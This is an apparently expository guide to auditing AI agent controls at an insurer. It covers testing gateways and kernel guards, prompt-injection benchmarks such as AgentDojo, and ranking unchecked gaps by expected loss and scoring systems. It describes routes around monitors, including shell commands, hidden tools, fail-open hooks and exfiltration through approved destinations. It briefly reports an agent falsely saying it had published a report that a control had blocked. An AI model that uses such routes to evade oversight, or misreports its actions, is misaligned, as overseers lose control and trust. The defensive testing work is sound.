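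The list of tools an agent can see may be incomplete, because some MCP servers hide the tools that a user isn't allowed to call. Zhu and Wang cite research showing that a script can still call a hidden tool unless the server also refuses the call. The reviewer should therefore get the list from the server's settings, not from what the agent can see.

Another error is to give a service one row when it has two interfaces. The insurer's invoice agent pays garages through the gateway, while the claims agent uses the old payment interface. If the register has one row for "payment system" and the reviewer looks only at the invoice agent, they will mark the row "checked" and miss the 400 payments made through the old interface. Zhu and Wang describe the same problem in software that stores code, which checks when people grant access to a project through a window but not when they make the same change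 with a typed command.

If an agent can take the same action through two interfaces, each interface needs its own row even when both are checked, because the checks may treat the action differently. Shaw cites ToolRosetta, a test that presents the same action as either a code call or a shell command. On one benchmark, four of the five specialised guards tested had false-positive rates 21 to 47 percentage points higher for shell commands than for code calls.

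Separate rows can hide the fact that several actions lead to the same harm. Zheng and Yang point out that an agent could leak the same data through email, a web request, a browser, a shell command or another agent. They argue that a check must cover every path to an effect, not just one tool. The insurer's gateway checks every email, but the claims agent could also send customer data through the script's internet connection. The register should therefore group its rows by effect and count the "discloses customer data" group as unchecked if any path in it is unchecked.

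The hardest effects to list are those that need two actions, each of which the insurer permits. The claims agent can get customer data by reading claims or policy records, and can send it out by email or through the script's connection, which makes four combinations. Both actions pass through the gateway in only one of these, reading a claim and then sending an email, and the gateway can stop that combination only if its rules take account of earlier actions.

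Seven types of action make only 21 pairs, so a reviewer can check them all for one agent. This soon becomes impractical with more agents or longer sequences. A quicker method is to list the actions that obtain sensitive data and the actions that send data out, and check only pairs with one action from each list. Zhu and Wang's system does something similar while the agent is running. It labels confidential documents when the agent reads them. If a later message to an outsider uses a labeled document, the system treats this as a disclosure, whichever interfaces the agent used. This works only if the label stays with the data through every step in between, and Zhu and Wang don't claim that the system tracks undeclared routes.

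Some combinations involve more than one agent. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisers' confidential information away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its permissions, but together they may break the rule. A reviewer who checks each agent separately won't notice.

The insurer's claims and invoice agents form a combination like this. Suppose the claims agent misreads a letter and changes a garage's bank details to the wrong account. The next week, the invoice agent sends a £1,800 payment to that garage through the gateway, which approves it because the supplier is known and the amount is under £5,000. The register lists all the invoice agent's payments as "checked", so it needs a separate entry for the combination, marked "unchecked" and assigned to the owners of both agents.

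## Testing whether the checks work on the running system

The insurer's register marks the claims agent's emails as "checked" because a reviewer read the gateway's settings and found the emails in its log. Neither source would reveal a second email route that bypasses the gateway, or an update that stopped the gateway from applying one of its rules. To find such faults, the insurer has to run test actions and record what happens.

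### The test procedure

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to run these tests in a fixed order, which the insurer could follow without using their software. It first sends an action that the control must refuse, and continues only if the control refuses it and the refusal appears in the log that the tester is collecting. A control may have started but not yet be enforcing anything, and testing it then would wrongly suggest that actions can bypass it.

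The insurer could test its gateway by trying to pay £6,000 to a dummy supplier whose bank account the insurer owns. The dummy supplier should be on the list of known suppliers, so that the £5,000 limit is the only reason to refuse the payment. If the gateway lets the payment through, the money moves between the insurer's own accounts.

The second step is to run a fixed set of harmless actions. guardscope has 15, including tool calls, file writes, program launches and direct network connections. It replays them through a real harness without a language model, so every run performs the same actions. The results show how the controls handle an action, but not how often an agent would choose it.

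The insurer needs at least one test action for each path in its register. For the claims agent, these might include emailing a test mailbox, paying £1 through the old payment interface, and saving a batch file that changes a dummy payee's bank details. A separate test system is safer, but it must have the same network rules and logins as the real one, or it might block a route that is open in production.

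The third step is to record what happened without relying on the control. guardscope uses Tracee, a sensor that records events in the operating system's kernel and can't be changed by the control under test. This record from the agent's machine might show a connection to the payment system but not a payment, so the insurer also needs evidence from the systems the agent connects to, such as the bank statement, the test mailbox and the payee list.

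Singh and Srinivasa (2026) collected this kind of evidence in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*. They judged 410 runs of a coding agent by the files it left behind and what reached two test servers, regardless of what the controls' logs contained. The agent's own account can't replace this evidence. In a smaller experiment, a control refused four attempts to publish a status report, and each time the agent said it had published the report.

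The last step is to compare the two records. guardscope puts an identifier in each request so that it can match them, and the insurer could do the same by giving every test payment a different amount. The comparison has these possible results:

| Control's record | Independent record | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Action took effect | Checked and allowed |
| Refused | No effect | Checked and refused |
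| Refused | Action took effect | Failed refusal |
| Nothing | Action took effect | Bypassed |
| Nothing | Something outside the policy blocked it | Prevented |
| Any other combination, or a missing record | | Indeterminate |

A "prevented" action and a "refused" one both leave the company's systems unchanged, but only a refusal comes from the control itself. If a firewall prevents the claims agent's script from reaching the internet, a later firewall change could turn "prevented" into "bypassed" even if the policy stays the same. A failed refusal is the most alarming result because the control logs a refusal even though the action went ahead. To detect this, guardscope confirms that each refused action left no trace in the kernel record.

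The insurer should also run the set once with the controls off. Singh and Srinivasa included an attack meant to make the agent change a protected file, but in some of their tests the agent didn't change the file even without restrictions. In those cases, the file staying unchanged with the restrictions on didn't show that the restrictions worked.

Some tests will produce no usable result, and leaving them out can make a control look more effective than it is. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, four of 12 attack runs against a guard called SafeAgents ended in an error in the model that judged its tool calls. Four of the other eight runs did harm, a rate of 50%. Depending on how the four failed runs would have ended, the rate across all 12 could have been anywhere from 33% to 67%.

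### What guardscope's runs found

Toyoda and colleagues ran the 15 actions against each of their eight designs for placing a check. Two results are especially useful together, one from a deployment that combined a harness's own permissions with Microsoft's gateway and the other from a deployment that used ActPlane, the control that works in the kernel.

| Deployment | The 7 tool calls | The 8 other actions |
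|---|---|---|
| Harness permissions and gateway | All checked | All bypassed |
| ActPlane | All bypassed | 7 checked, 1 bypassed |

With harness permissions and a gateway, the eight other actions took effect without a policy decision. They wrote files, started programs, connected directly to the network and read credentials. A company that looked only at the gateway's log would have seen seven tool calls, each with a decision.

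ActPlane also checked seven actions, all of them among the eight that the first deployment missed, so together the two deployments checked 14 of the 15. ActPlane allowed six of its seven and stopped the other by killing a program as it started. Nobody has tested the two deployments running together, but the result supports pairing a harness control with a kernel control. The insurer should report which actions a control checked, because the count alone, seven of 15, is the same for both deployments.

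ActPlane missed the tool calls because its developers had not attached it to the events that would have revealed them. The eighth miss was a type of network message that the developers had already documented as a gap.

The program launches are harder to explain, because the derived table of 15 paths shows that harness permissions check child programs, yet programs started without a check in these runs. The harness's own code probably started them directly, with no separate tool call to check, rather than through the path that the table calls a child program, which was not among the four paths tested. Toyoda and colleagues don't say this, but it is the only reading that fits both their table and their results.

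If this reading is right, nobody has yet tested the table's entry for child programs, and the insurer should start a test program both through the agent's shell tool and from inside another tool's code. A single "start a program" test could pass on one route while the other stayed open.

Rules that match a command's name need a similar pair of tests. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against running Git, a common program for storing code, doesn't match a custom program that does the same job. ActPlane could still detect that program's file and network activity, but it would need a rule covering that activity to stop the program.

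The gateway produced the same counts with a second, independently written harness, and most of the designs produced the same counts on two types of processor, which is reassuring. But the ActPlane run contained only one refusal, which is little evidence of how reliably ActPlane refuses. ActPlane also failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried. A routine system update could therefore disable a working control, and the refusal test would reveal this at once.

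### One policy at four enforcement points

An insurer with several enforcement points also needs to know whether they all apply the policy the same way. If the gateway blocks a £6,000 payment but a check in the agent's own code allows it, whether the payment goes through depends on which route the agent takes.

Shaw tested this in November 2026 by sending one policy's test cases through Oathpost's four enforcement points: a wrapper in the agent's code, a gateway, a network proxy and a coding-agent hook. The decision point could evaluate 1,540 cases. Shaw treated the wrapper's result as the standard and compared the other three points' results with it whenever they could carry the case. A recorder captured each request to the decision point, and a dummy tool recorded whether the action ran.

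In all 1,865 comparisons, the decision, the verdict on every rule and the contents of the audit record matched. This is good evidence that the gateway, the proxy and the hook passed on those requests accurately, but much weaker evidence that the decisions were right, because all four enforcement points consult the same decision point. If someone had typed £50,000 instead of £5,000 in the policy, all four would have approved the same excessive payments.

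In the exception, the hook didn't consult the decision point about certain calls, which left five cases undecided. The hook first measured the size of each request, using code that couldn't process certain unusual values. When that code failed, the hook treated the request as too large and stopped. The decision point could handle those values, and it refused the same requests when they arrived through the other three enforcement points.

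In a fail-closed session, the hook blocked the call, displayed the wrong reason and left no decision record. In a fail-open session, the coding agent's own permission settings determined whether the call ran, so a call that the policy prohibited could run. The hook also showed the user a message that "observe mode" had let the call run, when the system was supposed to be enforcing the policy.

Oathpost fails open by default, so a fault that would otherwise have caused a puzzling refusal created a possible bypass. Shaw demonstrated this on the hook alone, with a simulated decision point and no real coding agent, so the tests don't show a prohibited call running.

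None of the cases in Oathpost's own test suite triggered the defect. It appeared only after Shaw generated 1,360 more cases with extreme numbers, odd characters and unusual addresses. The insurer should include such values in its tests and count the decisions. If 300 test actions produced only 299 decisions, that would indicate this kind of fault even if every decision was correct. The insurer should also switch off the decision point on a test system and try a payment, to confirm that the fail mode is the one the insurer chose.

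The agreement covers less than the total of 1,865 suggests, because the hook could not represent 1,188 of the 1,540 cases (77%). For 857 of these, the test configuration omitted the action's destination, as it did for the gateway, so the hook might handle many of them correctly if the destination were included. The other 331 reflected limits of the hook itself, such as having no field for a credential's expiry date. Shaw reported all 1,188 separately instead of counting them as agreement, and the insurer should do the same with any rule that its tests can't reach.

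Shaw also deliberately broke the enforcement points to check whether the tests would detect the faults. In one version, the enforcement points dropped a call's arguments before consulting the decision point. This affected 217 cases, and in 97 of them the decision stayed the same because no rule depended on the missing arguments. In those 97, only comparing the recorded request with the original call revealed the loss.

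The insurer could have the same problem if its gateway stopped passing on invoice numbers. Every decision would stay correct until someone wrote a rule about duplicate invoices, and that rule would never apply. Comparing the requests would reveal the fault before anyone relied on such a rule.

The tests caught every deliberate fault of this kind that could have had an effect, but the faults came from a list written for those same tests. A harder trial made 149 small changes to the enforcement points' code, and the tests missed 73 of them. Some of those 73 did not affect the code's behavior, so the tests missed less than half of the real faults.

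Shaw built Oathpost, its test suite and the deliberate faults, and tested no other product. The defect is convincing because anyone can trace its cause, but someone else needs to reproduce the perfect agreement on a system they didn't build.

### When a checked action still does harm

All these tests can succeed for an action the company would never have wanted. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from tests of FORGE, a control that records the messages and tool results that could have influenced an action, then applies formal rules to them before the action runs.

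One test compared two policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in tool results to divert an agent from the user's task. The stricter policy refuses any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. The more flexible one checks where the details of each action came from, so it can allow an email if the user supplied the address. In 4,745 attacked runs per policy, AgentDojo scored 69 attacks as successful under the stricter policy and 80 under the flexible one.

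| What AgentDojo scored as a success | Stricter policy | Flexible policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt that FORGE blocked | 23 | 40 |
| Text in the agent's final answer | 46 | 36 |
| Hotel booking that the policy allowed | 0 | 3 |
| Software error | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **69** | **80** |

The blocked attempts did no harm, but AgentDojo counted them because it scores that task by the calls the agent tries to make, whether or not they run. Without them, the totals fall to 46 and 40, or about 1% of the attacked runs. Counting attempts can make a working control look worse than it is, which is a good reason to record effects.

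In the text cases, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel, and the hotel's name appeared in the agent's answer. FORGE checks tool calls, and an answer to the user isn't a tool call. The insurer has the same gap if its claims agent talks to customers in a chat window. The gateway could check every email and still miss the agent promising a customer in the chat that their claim would be paid.

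FORGE checked and wrongly allowed only the three bookings. The attack was an instruction to reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris. The user had asked for a hotel on the same dates, and the expensive one was in a trusted catalogue. The user had also set a price limit, but the policy had no rule for comparing the hotel's price with it. Three bookings are very few, but they are the clearest evidence here that a checked action can still be unsafe, because the control worked exactly as written.

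Both policies also stopped a lot of legitimate work. When there was no attack, the agent completed 79% of its tasks with no runtime control, 57% under the flexible policy and 32% under the stricter one. The insurer's test set needs to include actions that the control must allow, because a gateway that refused everything would pass every refusal test.

Palumbo and colleagues used a language model to translate an airline's written rules into formal policies. Each of five translations matched a model's judgement on every decision in a set of recorded runs, but in later tests one of them blocked a legitimate cancellation in all five attempts. The recordings included only three cancellation decisions, all refusals, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have looked correct.

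A check that approves destinations can also work as intended and still allow harm. Singh and Srinivasa put a coding agent in a sandbox with no network access. None of the 14 attack runs did harm, but only six of eight legitimate runs succeeded, because the other two had to upload a report. They then let a program outside the sandbox forward requests to approved destinations. All eight legitimate runs succeeded, but two of the attacks sent a secret to the approved destination, because the rule didn't check the contents of requests.

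The test can also miss this kind of harm. In another experiment, Singh and Srinivasa's detector missed three disclosures because it didn't recognise the form the secret was in. The researchers found these disclosures only by going back to the messages that had arrived. The insurer should keep the full contents of its test messages so that it can check for disclosures the test missed.

Sometimes a check gives the wrong answer because it lacks a fact. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains three files with ordinary names, but one is a planning document that only managers and HR may read. The agent receives no information about the restriction, so it shares all three.

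Wu and Gong wrote 60 risky cases like this and ran them with five models, each of which broke the policy in 54 to 59 cases (90% to 98%). These rates don't show how often this happens in a real company, because the researchers deliberately hid the deciding facts and told the agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions.

A simple check that searched the visible content for things like sums of money and the word "salary" caught about 40% of the violations. Another check, Sentinel, had access to the hidden facts about people and documents. It was right in 93% of runs but missed 37 of 304 violations, mainly because its rules didn't cover every situation. Commercial products would probably do better than the simple check. Sentinel had an advantage because the same researchers wrote its rules and the test cases.

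Sentinel also had a complete set of records, which few companies have. In a simulation, Wu and Gong removed people and documents from the records at random. Sentinel caught every violation with complete records, 87% on average with 90% of the records left, and 52% with half of them left.

Suppose the insurer has a rule that the claims agent may send medical reports only to a customer's current solicitor. The gateway can apply this rule only if it has an up-to-date list of who represents whom. The insurer could test this by setting up two dummy solicitors, one current and one replaced, and trying to send the same report to each. If the gateway allows both or blocks both, it is missing either the rule or the up-to-date list.

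FORGE depends on the same kind of information. Palumbo and colleagues prove that it enforces its policy if every relevant action passes through it and the facts supplied to it are accurate. The proof assumes both conditions, so a company that buys a control with such a proof still has to test whether they hold.

### How much 300 successful tests prove

Suppose the insurer sends 300 varied test emails from the claims agent, and the gateway checks every one. If the gateway misses a share p of such emails, the chance that 300 tests reveal no miss is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. The largest p that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is:

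p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099

The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the gateway misses fewer than about 1% of them. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

A miss rate just under 1% may still be too high, because the claims agent sends 6,000 emails a month and almost 60 of them would go unchecked. Lowering the upper limit on the miss rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a miss.

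The result applies only to the paths the insurer tested. If all 300 actions were emails through the gateway, the result would not cover payments through the old interface, where the miss rate is 100%. If the insurer divided the actions equally between reading claims, updating claims and sending emails, each would have 100 tests and a limit of about 3%. The combined limit of 1% would apply only to an equal mix of the three.

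The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Sending the same email 300 times would reveal little more than sending it once. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, a control that searched messages for secrets failed in two of 36 attack runs. Both failures occurred in repeats of the same task, so they were one weakness observed twice. The insurer should vary the recipients, attachments, lengths and times of its test emails, preferably by modelling them on a random sample of real ones.

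Even a varied sample can easily miss a rare fault. The defect Shaw found affected five of the 1,360 generated cases, so a random sample of 300 would have had about a 29% chance of including none of them. Tests with deliberately unusual values are better at finding such faults, but they don't resemble ordinary work, so the insurer should exclude these tests when it calculates a miss rate.

If one of the 300 emails goes unchecked, the insurer should trace the cause before it calculates a new upper limit. The limit would rise only to about 1.6%, but software rarely misses an action by pure chance. A particular route or value probably caused the miss, and an agent that comes to rely on it, or an attacker who discovers it, could use it every time.

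## Deciding which gaps to deal with first

The claims agent can take four types of action that nothing checks: reading old policy records, changing payees' bank details, making payments through the old interface and downloading files through a script's internet connection. The insurer can't close all four gaps at once, so it has to rank them. The usual ranking methods give different orders, mostly because they measure different things.

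### Expected loss

The method most familiar to an insurer is to estimate each gap's average monthly cost by multiplying the number of actions by the chance that one goes wrong and the cost when it does. The counts below come from the register, but the chances and costs are invented.

| Gap | Actions a month | Chance that one goes wrong | Cost each time | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
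| Downloads | 40 | 1 in 1,000 | £50,000 | £2,000 |
| Old policy reads | 4,500 | 1 in 50,000 | £20,000 | £1,800 |
| Payee changes | 60 | 1 in 2,000 | £40,000 | £1,200 |
| Payments | 400 | 1 in 4,000 | £6,000 | £600 |

Downloads come first, policy reads second and payee changes third. Policy reads rank that high because the method takes account of volume, even though a single read is very unlikely to do harm. The method also puts leaked records and misdirected money into the same unit, so the insurer can compare either with the cost of closing a gap.

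Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula banks use for expected loan losses, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by the agent's blast radius. This separates how bad the harm is from how far it spreads, whereas the insurer's £40,000 for a payee change combines the two. The £40,000 assumes that one garage's next 22 invoices or so, at £1,800 each, go to the wrong account before anyone notices. The table doesn't allow for a mistake that changes hundreds of payees at once, which would cost far more.

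The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. Even if all 720 payee changes in a year went well, the insurer could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 240 go wrong, by the same reasoning as for the 300 test emails. At that rate, the expected loss would be £10,000 a month.

If the guess of 1 in 2,000 is ten times too low, the expected loss is £12,000 and payee changes come first. They would rank above downloads even at a rate of 1 in 1,100. But the same tenfold error in any other row would put that row's gap first instead, so the order in the table could easily change.

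### The worst an agent can finish

OpenAI advises security managers to prioritise by potential impact. Its guide describes an agent by three measures. The *effective blast radius* is the harm that remains possible with controls in place. The *reachable surface* is the data, systems and destinations the agent can reach and the actions it can take. The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious outcome it can produce before another independent decision is needed.

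The maximum completed effect is the most useful of these for ranking because a reviewer can work it out without guessing a probability. The insurer's import program accepts files of any size, so one batch file could redirect all 5,000 payees overnight. No person would have to approve anything before the next payments went out, and the gateway would approve the invoice agent's payments as usual. If the insurer owed each payee £1,800, it would send £9 million to the wrong accounts.

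This method puts payee changes first because each of the other gaps, taken alone, would do less harm at worst. If the bank holds payments beyond a daily total of £250,000 until a manager releases them, bad payments through the old interface could cost at most £250,000 a day. Reading a policy record doesn't by itself send it outside the insurer, and the script's connection can send out only what the agent has obtained elsewhere.

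Expected loss hides the difference because it averages rare disasters with ordinary mistakes. A £9 million loss once in 625 years averages £1,200 a month, which would only double the figure for payee changes. The insurer can easily absorb that amount, but losing £9 million in one night could be a serious problem. The insurer also cannot tell whether such a loss would happen once in 625 years or once in 60 years, and the higher rate would add £12,500 a month.

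Ranking by worst effect also has a weakness, because a reviewer can imagine a catastrophe for almost any agent that can run scripts. The insurer can limit this by counting only effects that a reviewer can trace through real permissions. For payee changes, the reviewer can point to the folder permission, the nightly import and the missing limit on file size.

The reviewer also has to check that a later decision could stop the harm. In OpenAI's example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies. If a person approves each reply, the agent can't send one on its own, but it has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them through another permitted path.

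*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes controlling blast radius with a budget. The company scores each resource from 0 to 1 for the harm an agent could do with it, and sets a ceiling for each agent. Before every action, a program updates how much of the budget the agent has used, and the agent can use only resources whose scores fit within what remains. An agent that receives delegated work never gets a larger blast radius than the agent that delegated it.

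This is a sensible way to contain agents whose actions all pass through the program that keeps the budget. It would be misleading for the insurer's gaps, because an unchecked action never draws on the budget. The score is also set per resource, so a file that changes one payee uses as much of the budget as a file that changes 5,000, unless the insurer adds a measure of size.

### What a decision tree takes into account

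Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces numerical scoring with a short series of questions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses its own version for software flaws (CISA, 2022). An analyst records whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether the attack would give partial or total control of the affected software. Each organisation then judges how much the flaw could affect essential work and public well-being.

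The answers lead to one of four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw within the standard update schedule, and a variant of Track adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing it sooner. "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

CISA applied the method to CVE-2025-12420, the ServiceNow flaw that let outsiders impersonate users and start agents. GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026) reproduces the decision, dated 14 January: exploitation "none", automatable "yes", technical impact "total". In CISA's tree, a flaw that attackers can automate and that gives total control leads to these outcomes:

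| Exploitation | Low impact on mission and well-being | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public proof of concept | Track | Track, with closer monitoring | Attend |
| Active | Attend | Act | Act |

A company that rated the impact of a flaw as medium could leave it to the normal update schedule, but would have to act as soon as possible if attackers started using it. CISA warns that the answer about exploitation describes only the evidence available at the time and is not a prediction of what attackers will do.

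On the same page, besides the severity score of 9.3, ServiceNow recorded that a proof of concept existed. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, gave 53% on 8 November, higher than for about 99% of flaws. The page still showed CISA's January answer of "none". Severity, evidence of past attacks and a forecast are different things, so these entries don't strictly contradict one another, but teams that each read only one of them could choose very different deadlines.

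CISA's three answers don't cover the agents a customer had connected to ServiceNow, so the public record is the same for a customer with no active agents and one whose agent could create administrator accounts. Customers can account for this difference only in their own impact ratings, which requires knowing what their agents can do.

The tree works even less well for the insurer's gaps. Nobody has reported an attack on any of them, so exploitation is "none". Automation is "no" because the old systems aren't on the internet, and CISA requires only one such effective barrier. Together, these answers mean that no gap can be rated higher than "Track with closer monitoring", whatever its impact. CISA designed the tree for flaws that attackers exploit, but the batch folder is working as intended, and an honest mistake could send payments to the wrong payees.

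CISA also doesn't offer "unknown" as an answer and asks analysts to make the most reasonable assumption based on past events. A newly deployed agent may have few past events. An insurer that knows nothing about a path could easily choose the mildest answer, which would undo the rule that unknown paths count as unchecked.

The method is still useful because organisations can write their own decision trees. The insurer could ask whether an agent can complete an action whose consequences the company couldn't absorb, whether anyone could reverse it in time, and whether text from outside can influence the agent. Staff can support the answers with evidence such as a permission or a missing limit. Many gaps will reach the same outcome in the tree, though, so the insurer will still need a way to rank them.

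### Severity scores for agents

The ServiceNow flaw's score of 9.3 comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has extended CVSS to agents in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The current version of AIVSS is 0.8 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 19 March 2026).

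AIVSS starts with the CVSS score and adds part of the distance to 10. An assessor scores ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools and memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. The calculation is:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists and 0.5 if nobody has reported an exploit. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default, reasoning that attackers can quickly turn a proof of concept into an attack. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or missing controls to 0.67 for strong, tested ones.

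In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant. The flaw's CVSS score is only 2.1, and the ten features add up to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, so the final score is 7.1. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent rather than concentrating on the flaw. An ordinary severity score wouldn't lead to this useful advice.

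However, AIVSS is not very good at separating one serious problem from another. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their final AIVSS scores run only from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated "critical" and three "high". OWASP also warns users not to rank findings within a band by their decimals, so ten quite different problems end up in two groups.

The insurer's four gaps also all belong to the same agent, so the uplift can change their order only if the assessor scores the agent's features separately for each gap, as OWASP does in its examples. If the features add up to 6.5 for every gap and the other factors stay the same, gaps with CVSS scores of 4.0 and 8.0 would get 7.8 and 9.3. The difference is smaller, but the order is the same. Before applying the uplift, someone would also have to invent CVSS scores for a shared account or a batch folder, which are not ordinary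 software flaws.

One of the ten features measures how freely the agent can change identity, and a fixed service account scores 0. This makes sense for an agent with its own narrow account. But the claims agent reads policy records through an account that several programs share, so a score of 0 would leave out one of the main reasons for concern.

A threat's AIVSS score also depends on which version of AIVSS is used. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) used version 0.5 to score 48 threats to a protocol for payments by agents. That version averages the CVSS score with the agent score, so a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 could score 6.3. Under version 0.8, the same threat would score at least 8.9 unless the company had controls that lowered the score. A company that compares this year's scores with last year's should check that both use the same formula.

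Even established scoring systems disagree. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a Microsoft index of exploitability. Agreement between systems ranged from −0.01 to 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, note that only five of the 2025 study's 600 flaws appeared in all four systems' top-100 lists. They also cite a survey of 196 CVSS users in which people rated the same flaws differently from one another and sometimes from their own earlier ratings.

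Hellsten and colleagues then applied four systems to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015. The systems again disagreed enough that the choice of system could change what a defender fixed first. Some of the researchers work for Lockheed Martin, which makes one of the four systems, but the disagreement fits the earlier findings. A company therefore can't treat a high score from one system as a general measure of urgency, although the disagreements don't prove that the scores are wrong.

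### Factors that move a gap up

Some features of a gap should raise its priority under any method, because they make its harm larger, more likely or harder to notice.

**Irreversibility** matters most. Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible. The proof assumes that a review can't intercept the action before it takes effect, which is true of the insurer's nightly import. Their numbers are illustrative, but the argument doesn't depend on them. An alarm the next morning could prevent later payments to the wrong account but couldn't undo those already made.

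*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, lists a move from tools that perceive to tools that act as one factor that raises risk. This is a reasonable general rule, but a reviewer who ranked every "read" action last would miss irreversible harm, such as the leak of a customer's medical report.

**Untrusted text** makes a gap more likely to cause harm. The guess of 1 in 2,000 for payee changes covers only honest mistakes, but the claims agent also reads letters and emails from strangers, and a fraudster could send it a convincing request for new bank details. A fraudster who found wording that worked would reuse it and target the payees who receive the most money, so the insurer's past error rate would be of little use for estimating the risk.

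**Shared credentials** increase the potential harm and make it harder to revoke the agent's access, as with the old payment interface. For policy reads, the reviewer should estimate the loss from everything the shared account can access, which may be far more than the records the agent normally uses.

**Poor logging** raises the cost of a mistake by delaying its discovery. The £40,000 figure for a payee change assumes that 22 payments go astray. If the insurer noticed after two, it would lose £3,600. Poor logging also makes a gap look safer than it is, because a team that never learns about failures will guess that they are rare. The insurer should therefore treat a log with no incidents as a reason to lower a gap's priority only if the log would have recorded one.

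**Combinations** of actions that look minor separately can create a serious gap. OpenAI's guide singles out access to sensitive data combined with the ability to send data out, and a command shell combined with unrestricted internet access. The claims agent has the first combination, because its policy reads give it access to sensitive data and its script's connection lets it send data out. Neither is checked. Ranked together, the two gaps have an expected loss of £3,800 a month, and their worst effect is much more serious than that of either gap alone.

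Cong, He and colleagues (2026) show in *LatentRiskBench* how easily a company can overlook such combinations. They built 100 workflows in which the last action looked routine but broke a policy because of something earlier, such as a missing approval. A check that received only the last action detected 9% of the violations, while one that also reconstructed the earlier steps detected 96%.

An audit of four weeks of work by an online retailer's marketing agent found that only 8% of outcomes broke a policy. The agent still had a residual risk score of 0.61, because many of its proposed actions would have broken policy given what had happened earlier. In one case, a routine step would have sent a draft containing internal prices to an outside marketing platform. A ranking based on past incidents would probably have put this agent near the bottom. The audit covered only one company, and a language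 model carried it out, though the model agreed closely with human reviewers on a benchmark.

The insurer should use these factors to revise its estimates rather than add a point for each. Some factors multiply, because untrusted text makes a bad payee change more likely and poor logging makes every bad change more expensive. Adding points would also give a missing log the same weight on a harmless action as on a payment.

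### Whether to use invented probabilities

A sceptic could object that the expected-loss table is falsely precise. Nobody has measured how often the claims agent misreads a policy record, so "1 in 50,000" is a guess, and multiplying it by two other numbers makes it look like a finding. Managers may then argue over the £200 difference between downloads and policy reads. Worse, someone who wants a particular gap fixed first can choose a probability that puts it at the top of the table.

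The usual reply is that a team without numbers makes the same guesses but doesn't write them down. If the insurer starts with payments because "money matters most", it is assuming that payments cost more than downloads. With the other figures in the table unchanged, that is true only if the payment error rate is more than three times the estimate. Someone in accounts can dispute the assumption once it is written down. They can't do that with an unranked list, and the team still has to choose which gap to deal with first.

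Rating risks as "high" or "medium" still relies on judgement, and two readers can have very different ideas of what "medium" means. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) rates the risks of four protocols this way. Its ratings may be sensible, but it acknowledges that they aren't based on incident data because the protocols are so new.

Guesses are unavoidable, but that doesn't justify printing a single figure. If each probability could be three times too high or too low, the expected loss is between about £670 and £6,000 a month for downloads, and between £200 and £1,800 for payments. Those ranges overlap, as do all the others in the table, so the insurer can't rank its four gaps by expected loss.

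*AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which proposes a standard description of an agent's tools, credentials and controls, similarly treats its scores as a guide to what people should look at first. A second scoring method produced a broadly similar order, but the cut-offs between categories still need calibration. The insurer should be equally cautious about a rule such as "close anything above £1,500 a month", because a small change in a guess could move a gap across the threshold.

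### What to do when the methods disagree

When two methods rank the gaps differently, the team should find the assumption that causes the disagreement and check it. Averaging the ranks would only hide the reason. For example, payee changes rank third by expected loss because the table is based on the assumption that one mistake affects one payee, but they rank first by worst completed effect because one file can change every payee.

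The insurer should start by deciding how large a loss it could absorb, say £1 million. It should then give top priority to any gap that could cause a larger loss before another independent decision is made, even if the expected loss is small. These gaps include payee changes and, if the shared account can open most customers' records, the combination of policy reads and the script's connection.

The insurer should deal with payee changes before the combination, because their worst effect could happen more easily. A single formatting error in a batch file could put the wrong bank details against every payee, without an attacker. The combination's worst effect, a large leak, would require the agent to collect thousands of records and send them somewhere, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Within the combination, the script's connection is the better place to start, since it has the higher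 expected loss and carries only 40 downloads a month.

Payments come last because they have the lowest expected loss and the bank's hold limits how much can be lost in a day. But if the hold turned out not to apply to the old interface, losses from payments might also exceed the £1 million limit.

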